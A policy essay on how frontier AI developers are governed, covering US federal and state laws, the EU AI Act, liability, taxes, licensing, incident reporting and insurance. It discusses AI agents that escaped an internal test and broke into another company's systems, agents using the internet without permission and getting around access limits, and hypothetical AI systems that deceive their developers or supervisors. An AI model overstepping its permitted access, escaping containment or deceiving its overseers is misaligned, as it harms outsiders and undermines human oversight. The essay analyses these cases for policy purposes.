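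This worry has some basis. According to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Emil Michael, a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". The administration had also been fighting Anthropic since February over the company's work for the Defense Department, which makes it hard to tell how much of the June decision was about safety. The Center for American Progress accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them too. It objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of any appeal.

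### The White House Accord

The administration took a gentler approach in the fall. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers:

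1. Controls during training and use that track dangers such as cyberattacks and keep models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems.
3. An outside auditor that checks them independently.
4. An independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and enforces repairs.

The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding", but it starts from a better position than Responsible Care did. The chemical industry took sixteen years to make outside certification compulsory for its members, while the Accord includes auditors from the start. The Accord's first layer also covers break-ins at other companies, which harm outsiders, and the chemical evidence suggests that outside inspectors help most with that kind of harm.

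How much the auditors can achieve will depend on the standards they audit against. At a December 3 meeting with the task force, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors could start work a month before those standards exist. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January to review compliance.

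The Cato Institute points out that no agency is responsible for judging whether companies keep these commitments, and that nothing defines what counts as a failure. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, goes further and calls self-regulation "tantamount today to no regulation". It argues that only rules that apply before harm occurs would work, because nobody could pay for an AI catastrophe.

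Audits can have legal effects even when no agency reads them, so "no regulation" is an exaggeration. If an auditor warns a board that its test computers are insecure and an AI agent then escapes from them, the company will find it harder to argue in court that it could not have foreseen the accident. The company therefore expects to pay for a larger share of the harm, unless Congress grants immunity to companies that take part in audits. But this also gives the company a reason to hire an auditor who writes vague reports. Groups that want mandatory audits, such as the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, said in WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful.

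Trump announced the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due around the beginning of February 2027. The task force is also considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable, so although it grew out of a partnership with these companies, it could still recommend treating them more as sources of risk.

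### What companies promise on their own

Large developers also have their own safety policies, which describe the dangers they test for and the safeguards they will use. A company can change such a policy when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were not good enough for the models it was building. In February 2026 it dropped that promise from its policy. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

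A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops while the others continue, the most capable models may come from less careful companies. But the new condition writes the effect of racing in the earlier model into company policy. It removes the promise when it would matter most, because a developer is most tempted to skip precautions in a close race.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well companies had kept eight commitments from 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, they scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

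The low score for security is surprising, because a company has its own reasons to stop thieves from copying its most valuable product. The score probably reflects secrecy more than neglect, since the study could credit only what companies disclosed, and few want to describe their defenses. An outsider can't tell secrecy from neglect, which is the basic problem with promises that nobody verifies.

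The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of AI, relies more on expert judgment. For the summer 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, outside reviewers graded seven companies on 33 indicators. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent existential disasters. These grades depend on the reviewers' standards, and the institute's own views may have influenced what it asked them to grade. Both studies came before the incidents of 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened despite OpenAI's score of 83 percent. They therefore can't show whether companies with higher scores ran safer tests.

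### Would SB 53 have covered Hugging Face?

California's SB 53 turns some of these promises into law. According to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, it has applied since January 2026. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model using more than a set amount of computing power must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law lists topics the framework must address but mostly lets the developer decide how to address them. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore drop its promise to pause without violating SB 53.

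Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognizes four kinds:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to model weights, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
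4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, and even the $100 million in computing power that the company's chief executive asked for is only a tenth of the damage threshold.

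This leaves only the fourth category. OpenAI could argue that the test encouraged the agents to attack computers. The state could answer that the test measured hacking and was not designed to make agents deceive OpenAI. But the state would also have to show that the agents did deceive OpenAI and that this made a catastrophe materially more likely. SB 53 is the closest thing in force to an American accident rule for AI, but it probably did not clearly require a report of the year's best-known accident.

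The penalties are small too. The maximum of $1 million per violation is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company classed as a "large developer", and only the attorney general can enforce the law. When California sued OpenAI in November, the main reported claims were unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. This suggests the state found general law more useful, although an unfair competition claim can also rest on violations of other statutes.

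The main strength of California's law is its effect on disclosure. The state can punish a developer that makes false statements about catastrophic risk or ignores its own published framework. Incident reports are confidential, but from 2027 the state will publish an anonymized summary each year. Because there are so few developers, the state may have to leave out the most useful details to avoid revealing which developer was involved.

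New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law but will require reports within 72 hours and allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 under SB 315, according to Tam, and Connecticut has a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal risk reporting. The Illinois audits address the largest gap in California's law, because a state that relies on a company's own reports may never learn of problems the company missed. But the audits will begin almost a year and a half after the break-in at Hugging Face.

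### Europe and the FTC

The EU AI Act gives officials the most power on paper. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and order a company to restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

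These powers were four months old in December, too new to show whether the Commission will use them firmly. They are also better suited to released models than to internal tests, because the Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so lawyers could argue about whether it applies when an agent leaves its test computer and gets into a real company's systems. A developer that never meant to test its model on that company would have a fairly good case that it does.

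The closest thing to ordinary federal enforcement in the United States is an FTC investigation, opened by chairman Andrew Ferguson, into whether several leading AI companies have engaged in unfair or deceptive practices. The law firm Baker Botts expects the commission to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents.

The law on unfair practices fits the argument about hazard surprisingly well. It lets the commission act when a practice causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh, which resembles the economists' complaint about harm to people who had no say in the activity. The law on deception could also make the voluntary commitments partly enforceable, since a company that publicly promises to audit its controls and then doesn't may have deceived its customers. But this gives companies a reason to keep their commitments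 general, because vague promises are harder to break.

Ferguson is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, so he both investigates the companies and helps run the group that works with them. Agencies that both regulate and work with an older sector typically keep the two roles separate. He has warned that companies might use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, so he may be skeptical of them as partners too. The inquiry has not yet produced a public case.

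Congress may change how frontier developers are governed. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Hashim, Irwin and Ford count three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models, and they think one would in effect make the administration's current approach official. But Trump will still be president, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain.

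### Developers that stopped

Developers slowed down in 2026 when no known rule required it, which is the best evidence against the charge that they are polluters regulating themselves. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding good results) for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

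OpenAI went further in September, after another agent got around the limits on its internet access. It paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools such as web browsers. It then shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

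These decisions were expensive for companies in a close race, and they are hard to reconcile with the simple view that developers ignore any harm they don't have to pay for. Early Responsible Care never asked a chemical company to stop production. Anthropic and OpenAI also promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which the Accord does not require.

The timing of the pauses makes them weaker evidence of unprompted caution. OpenAI does not appear to have paused in May, when one of its teams first saw an agent using the internet without permission. It paused after a victim had publicized an attack. By September, state attorneys general had warned it to preserve its records, so it had good reason to expect lawsuits. The September pause is still the best example of caution, because OpenAI caught that agent itself within minutes and no known victim had complained.

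The companies also decided for themselves how long to stop and when it was safe to resume. Such decisions may be harder in future. According to the Common Dreams article, Anthropic is preparing to go public and has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade. It can't cancel about 80 percent of that, so it would owe more than $400 billion even if it stopped training, which makes a long pause much more expensive.

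A pause also does little for outsiders unless they can learn from it. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, said in remarks published by the institute that voluntary reports from companies "have proven insufficient". He wants mandatory reports, investigations of serious incidents and a clearer view of how companies use their models internally.

### What would OpenAI's blueprint bind it to?

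OpenAI has also asked for binding rules. In its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, it argued that democratic governments must set the rules because the world needs more than voluntary commitments. Reuters reported that the company called for mandatory national safety rules again in September. A company that wanted only self-regulation would not normally ask for binding rules, though it might if it expected regulation anyway and hoped to influence it.

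The blueprint contains real duties. Developers would have to:

- evaluate their models for severe risks and publish how they manage them;
- hire an independent auditor every year;
- report critical incidents involving deployed models;
- protect unreleased model weights and employees who raise concerns;
- submit the most capable models to CAISI before public release, once CAISI has enough staff and equipment.

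CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response, then decide whether to release the model. This would be a clear improvement on the secret framework under the June order, because customers and journalists could see when a company had ignored a warning. But Khan, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that publicity and later lawsuits are weakest against a catastrophe, since neither can undo one.

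The blueprint would also let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. If developers submitted sixteen models in a year and CAISI could finish only ten evaluations on time, six models could be released without a finished evaluation, and the rule doesn't ensure that these would be the safest six. Developers would benefit if CAISI were underfunded. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. She estimates that a draft House bill would give CAISI roughly $100 million a year, and she expects hiring to be the main difficulty because developers can pay experts much more.

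The annual audits have a similar weakness to the Accord's, because the developer would choose and pay its auditor. Khan adds that the auditor would check whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether its public reports are complete or what it has removed from them. Few qualified auditors exist, and she thinks government staff could do the assessments instead, perhaps sooner and more independently, because there are so few frontier developers. CAISI would also work with developers on methods for measuring some of the most serious risks, so the companies would help decide what counts as dangerous.

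OpenAI might benefit most immediately from the blueprint's proposal that Congress override state rules on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. Khan worries that Congress could cancel SB 53 on the day a federal law passed, while CAISI's methods and a supply of auditors would take years to develop. During those years, developers could have fewer enforceable duties than they have now. Congress could avoid this gap by leaving each state rule in force until its federal replacement is working.

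The blueprint also would not have required OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face, because its duty to report incidents covers deployed models and the agents were taking part in an internal test. A separate proposal for periodic outside assessments covers powerful models that a company uses internally and how the company monitors them, so an assessor might have noticed OpenAI's weak monitoring before July.

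Anthropic published a competing proposal eight days after OpenAI's. According to Khan, it would create a testing system modeled on the FAA's, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The two companies thus disagree about whether the developer should make the final decision on a dangerous model.

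## What would rules aimed at the source look like?

Lawmakers could let the government block a release, as Anthropic proposes. They could also make developers pay for the harm they cause, tax them on the risks they take, or require them to report warning signs so that officials can order repairs. All of these rules target the danger that developers create for other people, and each requires information about AI that is hard to get.

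### Paying for harm, however careful

In most American lawsuits over accidents, the victim has to prove that the defendant was negligent, or took less than reasonable care. Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite. These activities generally have to be uncommon and create a large risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Driving kills far more people than blasting, but almost everyone drives, so drivers usually pay only if they were negligent.

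The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that the choice between negligence and strict liability affects how much of an activity a company does, as well as how carefully it does it. Suppose a developer could run four hazardous tests, worth $20 million, $10 million, $4 million and $1 million to it. Even with reasonable care, each has a 1 percent chance of doing $500 million of harm to outsiders, an expected loss of $5 million. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer doesn't pay for that harm, so it runs all four tests. Under strict liability, it pays for any harm it causes, so it runs only the first two. Expected harm falls by $10 million, while the developer gives up tests worth $5 million.

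Porcaro wants to treat advanced AI as abnormally dangerous because no safeguards a company adopts can remove all of its risk to computer systems. Juries would then not have to interpret the latest research to decide how a reasonable developer would have designed its model. The law professor Gabriel Weil makes a similar case in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, comparing frontier AI development to keeping wild animals.

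AI fits some parts of the legal test better than others. Porcaro acknowledges that courts have traditionally used the doctrine for physical harm, and the break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody. Whether the activity is uncommon depends on how a court describes it, since hundreds of millions of people use AI but only a few companies test frontier models with their safeguards lowered. Some of the 2026 accidents, such as Anthropic's, were also easy to prevent, so a court might decide that negligence law was enough for them. Porcaro suggests that state legislatures could settle these questions.

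The best argument for strict liability is that it rewards companies for inventing new precautions. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) points out that a negligence rule requires only well-established safety practices, and nobody has yet established practices that make highly capable AI reliably safe. Under strict liability, a developer pays for every accident, so it gains from any precaution that prevents one, including precautions that no court or regulator has thought of.

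Critics worry that this would discourage useful work. In the example above, the third test might be worth $4 million to the developer and another $10 million to the public, but strict liability would stop it. Weil answers that the government should pay for such public benefits directly, through grants or prizes, rather than by letting developers pass their risks on to others.

### When the company can't pay

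Even strict liability can't make a company pay more than it has. If a developer worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of harm, it bears at most a tenth of the loss. A precaution that lowered the chance of this disaster by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $1 billion to society but no more than $100 million to the developer. If the precaution cost $300 million, the developer would refuse to pay for it.

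Weil proposes making developers pay for such risks when a smaller accident reveals them. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, tricks people into taking part and hides the deception from the humans and the other AI system supervising it. The drug harms 100 participants, who each lose $100,000. A jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would divide that $2 billion among the participants as punitive damages, giving each of them $20 million on top of compensation. The company can afford these damages, and the prospect of paying them would make other developers take the risk of catastrophe into account.

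The size of the award is harder to get right than the example suggests. If only one in ten systems this dangerous caused a smaller accident, a developer deciding whether to deploy one would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The award would have to be $20 billion for the expected payment to match the risk. If only one in a hundred did, the award would have to be $200 billion, and the $100 billion company again could not pay it.

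Weil accepts that his method works poorly when such warnings are unlikely. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also concedes that companies might work hard to eliminate the small accidents while doing little about the catastrophe. He would therefore base the award heavily on how closely the accident was connected to the larger danger, so that preventing such accidents would also tend to prevent the catastrophe.

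Existing law is also an obstacle. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards more than nine times the compensation would rarely satisfy the Constitution. Weil's award is 200 times the compensation. A state could drop the recklessness requirement by statute, but it couldn't override a constitutional limit.

Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous abilities increase. A company that could neither buy a policy nor raise enough money to cover itself could not deploy the model. The company would therefore face the cost before an accident happens, though a requirement that began at deployment would have come too late to cover OpenAI's July test.

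He rejects the nuclear industry's shared insurance as a model because the public bears any losses above its limit, and those extreme losses are the ones he most wants AI developers to think about.

### A tax on risk

A tax would charge developers before anything went wrong, and no victim would have to sue. Ideally, it would equal the expected harm that each additional unit of an activity does to others. If releasing a model had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the right charge would be $1 billion. If the chance were one in 100,000, it would be $10 million. Nobody can reliably tell these two cases apart, and Faivre and Cen describe estimates of catastrophic risk as inherently speculative.

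Weil explains why a tax suits climate change better than AI. A tax requires an estimate of the harm in advance. Economists can estimate the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide, although they can't trace a particular flood to a particular factory. With AI, it's hard to say how much danger a single training run adds, but investigators can often trace an accident to the model that caused it, and that evidence can be used in a lawsuit afterward.

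Tax collectors can measure computing power, electricity or sales, but none of these is a close measure of danger. A developer that tests its agents on well-isolated computers may use as much computing power as a careless rival, and would then owe the same tax on it. Faivre and Cen discuss credits for companies that meet safety benchmarks, which would reward the careful developer. But officials would have to choose the benchmarks and check the results, so they would need much of the knowledge that the tax was supposed to make unnecessary. Companies could also move their computing to places with lower taxes.

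A tax makes more sense as a way to pay for oversight. Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI in the 2026 fiscal year. A levy of 0.5 percent on one company with $20 billion in revenue would raise $100 million, and officials could set that rate without estimating the odds of a catastrophe. Fees on tobacco companies already help pay for tobacco regulation. Faivre and Cen add that Congress can pass many tax measures by a simple majority, avoiding the Senate filibuster. But Congress would have to reserve the money for oversight, or it could go to something else.

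### Licensing the company

A licensing agency can act before anyone is hurt, and it can stop a company from running a dangerous test even if the company couldn't pay for a catastrophe. The agency would first need to know whom to license. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules should target companies instead of models.

SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, shows how hard it is to choose which models to regulate. The bill would have covered models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Shortly before or after such a rule takes effect, a company may find a way to get the same abilities from less training. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. If a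 law instead applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities, developers could avoid it by not looking for those abilities.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. Spending changes more slowly than training methods do, and the threshold would exempt small companies. The rules for covered companies could range from publishing information about their riskiest activities to holding operating licenses like those of nuclear plants, with constant inspections. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't endorse a particular point in this range and say they may disagree with each other about it.

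Rules that cover the whole company would apply to its internal tests, including tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A company license could require developers to monitor their test computers and shut down a test when an agent escapes.

A company might try to escape the rules by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that such tricks would be obvious in an industry with so few frontier developers. They have no comparable answer for dangerous models made by companies that spend less than the threshold.

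Weil raises a deeper objection, that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. A developer could meet every condition of its license and still cause a disaster that regulators did not anticipate. This is a good reason not to treat a license as proof of safety, but it matters less for basic precautions. Regulators can require someone to respond when an AI agent gets onto the internet without permission, even if they don't know how to make the system safe in general.

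### Reporting the near misses

Ortega works for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior. He models his incident regime on those of industries where one failure could kill thousands of people. He cites a 1975 study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which estimated that the worst reactor accident would cause about 3,000 immediate deaths. Hazardous biology belongs on his list because of accidents such as the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet laboratory, which killed 68 people within six weeks.

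In these industries, official rules define in advance what counts as an incident, including near misses and early signs of trouble. In aviation, the body that investigates accidents is separate from the FAA, which writes the rules. This matters because an agency that wrote a bad rule may be reluctant to blame that rule for a crash.

Ortega's plan would require developers to report anything that undermines their written case for a model's safety. It would also let officials coordinate an emergency response and examine the model, including some of its internal workings.

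The main advantage is that officials only need to recognize when something happens that the developer said would not. They don't need to put a price on a catastrophe. If the regime covered internal tests, a developer might have to explain why its agents could not leave their isolated computers. The unauthorized internet use that OpenAI saw in late May would have disproved that explanation, and a prompt report would have given officials more than a month to act before the break-in at Hugging Face.

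The weakest point of this approach is that the developer writes the safety case against which officials measure events. A company that makes narrow or vague claims has less to report. Officials would therefore need the power to reject an inadequate safety case, which would bring the regime closer to licensing. They would also depend on the company to notice an event and recognize what it meant.

### Is there a limit to what developers would owe?

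Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later advised the White House on AI, gives the most thorough argument against making developers pay for their customers' misuse. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), he compares AI to electricity and the telephone. A swindler's victims can't sue the phone company, and every computer crime uses electricity. He argues that intelligence has even more uses than either, so almost any harm someone could do with it is foreseeable. Ball thinks making developers pay for all of it would be like charging them for the "negative externalities of civilization itself", which no company could afford.

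Ball also doubts that courts would find the right defendant. Manus, a Chinese AI agent, ran partly on Anthropic's models and sold mainly to Western customers. If someone had used it to cause harm, Anthropic would have been by far the easiest company to sue, whatever its share of the blame. Lawsuits are expensive too. He reports that only about half the money paid in such cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent in the federal program for people injured by vaccines.

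But his objection doesn't extend to accidents in a developer's own tests. In April 2025, more than a year before the break-in at Hugging Face, he wrote that if an OpenAI model escaped from a test and began defrauding people, the company "could and likely should" be liable. So a leading critic of AI liability would hold developers liable for the incidents for which they are most clearly responsible.

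For misuse, his comparison with the telephone is only partly convincing. A phone company only carries a criminal's words, whereas a frontier model can supply skills the criminal lacks. Developers that host their own models can also watch for abuse, as Anthropic did when it detected the Chinese hacking group in 2025. The law could limit liability to misuse that a developer could have prevented at reasonable cost, much as banks must look for signs of money laundering but don't have to repay every victim of fraud. But courts would have to decide what is reasonable, so the rule would lack the simplicity that makes strict liability attractive.

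Ball also notes that many industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country, so his examples support replacing lawsuits with regulation more than leaving developers alone. He accepts that any sound system must make developers bear some meaningful part of the harm their products do to others.

### Would insurers make developers careful?

Insurance can change how much liability encourages an AI company to be careful. If premiums depend on how careful the company is, insurance preserves that incentive and turns a rare, enormous cost into a regular bill. If careful and careless companies pay the same premium, insurance removes much of the incentive.

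Cyber insurance mostly failed this test, according to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the market grow, believing that insurers would discover which defenses worked and reward companies that used them. Instead, most insurers set prices by a company's revenue and industry. They had little data because many attacks went unreported, and attackers changed their methods so fast that one year's losses did little to predict the next year's. A jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers.

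Insurers also relied on questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used two-step logins even if it had forgotten to turn them on for some old accounts. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers with helping to make such logins standard, so they may have done some good. But encouraging one well-known precaution is much easier than judging the safety of a new model. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers often can't see which models their customers use or whether the customers' stated controls exist.

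Insurers might do better with frontier developers because there are so few of them. An insurer with thousands of customers can't inspect each one closely, but it could send engineers to a company that wanted billions of dollars of coverage. Having so few developers also makes the risk harder to spread, since one flaw shared by several of them could produce claims from all of them at once. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which pay investors interest but take their money if a specified disaster occurs. These bonds could raise more money than insurers have, but investors would still need to estimate the risk.

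Mandatory incident reports would provide some of the data that cyber insurers lacked. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require reports, audits and tests early instead of waiting for insurers to solve the problem. Their evidence is a reason to add other rules aimed at developers rather than rely on liability alone. A legislature could also require developers to pay a large first share of any claim themselves, so that they would have a reason to be careful even if their insurance was badly priced.

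### Who knows enough to write the rules?

Ball expects a central regulator to defer to the companies it oversees, because they know far more about the technology. He also worries that doctors, lawyers and teachers whose work AI might replace could lobby the regulator for rules that protect their jobs and have little to do with safety. Finally, he warns that the regulator could be underfunded, citing the agency that enforces export controls on AI chips, which had outdated computers and too little funding even though both parties in Congress often praised it.

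A levy on developers could help with the funding. Ball acknowledges that the American and British AI safety institutes hired able experts despite government pay and slow recruitment. Regulators also don't need to know everything the companies they regulate know. Under the chemical accident rule, the plant's owner works out what could go wrong and the EPA checks the work. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of frontier AI regulation, at least for now, is to give the public and policymakers a better understanding of the risks. On that view, the government's ignorance is a reason to start with disclosure and inspection and postpone detailed technical rules.

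Courts would face the same problem, because juries know even less about AI than regulators do. Weil replies that a jury decides after a particular system has failed in a particular way, so it has evidence that a regulator writing rules in advance would lack. This is true of small accidents, but it helps little if a catastrophe happens without a smaller accident first.

### Would the danger move elsewhere?

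If American frontier developers faced strict rules, attackers might use other developers' models instead. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only six to nine months. At that pace, an open equivalent of Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April, would arrive at the end of 2026 or shortly afterward. The article argues that restricting access concentrates power in a few companies and agencies and diverts attention from repairing vulnerable systems. It notes that the administration proposed cutting CISA's budget by $700 million for 2027 while tightening control over models.

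Liability could make this worse by driving American companies away from open models while foreign ones remain available. A developer can always put more safeguards on a model it hosts than on one that anyone can download and alter. Ball therefore expects any liability rule to act like strict liability for open models, since a plaintiff could always point to a precaution the developer gave up by releasing the model openly.

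Some of the danger can't move in this way. If an American developer isolates its test computers better, its customers have no reason to switch to a foreign model. A delay of six to nine months is also useful if defenders use it to fix the most serious flaws, as Project Glasswing tried to do. American rules could also cover foreign developers that sell to American customers, but would have little effect on a criminal who downloads an open model abroad.

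That last problem has no good answer yet. Weil would like a treaty under which the United States and China enforce each other's court judgments, but he doubts that it is feasible. He also describes a kind of harm that no lawsuit could address. If Meta published a model that Chinese companies learned from, and OpenAI's hurry to stay ahead then caused an accident, no court would make Meta pay for the damage.

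The Stimson Center's alternative, stronger defenses, would help against every developer's models. Ball and Ramakrishnan also favor investing heavily in protecting infrastructure if dangerous abilities spread widely. But stronger defenses are compatible with rules for developers. A tax on developers could pay for the repairs the Stimson Center wants, so the two approaches compete more for political attention than for money.

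### Protection with conditions

Ball's proposal combines both views of developers. A government commission would license several private organizations to set safety standards. If a developer chose to join one, met its standards and passed a yearly audit, victims could not sue it over customers' misuse of its models. The developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful, and it would remain liable for accidents with models it ran itself.

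If developers could choose their own inspectors, they might all choose the most lenient one. To deter negligence, Ball would let the commission revoke an inspecting organization's license, which would remove the protection of every developer that had joined it. But the commission might hesitate to do this, because there are only about five frontier developers and one decision could expose most of the industry to lawsuits on the same day. Milder penalties, such as fines for the inspecting organization, would be easier to use.

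The offer is also worth little to a developer that doesn't expect misuse lawsuits to cost it much. If certification costs $50 million a year and the company expects to lose $10 million to misuse claims, it will stay out. Stronger liability for companies outside the scheme would give them a reason to join, so people who want to protect developers in return for good behavior need some of the same laws as people who want to make developers pay.

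Full protection would leave a hospital without compensation if a criminal used a certified model to attack it. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the protection to smaller harms, such as those below $500 million. Above that amount, a court could presume that a certified developer had been careful but let victims prove otherwise. Another option is a fund for victims of AI misuse, similar to the vaccine program, which shields manufacturers from many lawsuits and uses a tax on vaccines to compensate people who are injured. Developers would still need to be audited, because careful and careless ones might pay the same tax.

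Protection from theft calls for a different approach. Weil, who would make liability the center of AI policy, accepts that developers may be unable to keep out a foreign government's hackers on their own, so he thinks security rules combined with direct government help may be justified. The table shows how a single law could combine these ideas.

| Event | Possible treatment |
|---|---|
| A foreign government tries to steal model weights | Officials warn and help the developer, provided that it meets security standards |
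| A customer misuses a certified developer's model | Certification limits the developer's liability, and a fund paid for by developers compensates victims |
| An agent escapes from a developer's test and harms an outsider | The developer reports it and pays, however careful it was |
| A developer hides an incident from its auditor | The developer loses its protection against misuse claims |

Some cases would fall between these categories. If an agent breaks into another company's systems to finish an ordinary task for a customer, the customer has not misused the model in any normal sense, and the developer was not testing it. Porcaro would let the victim collect the full amount from either the user or the company hosting the model. Those two would then have to settle between themselves who should have prevented the harm. The victim would be paid sooner, but a small business that had only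 hired an agent to do its bookkeeping could have to pay first.
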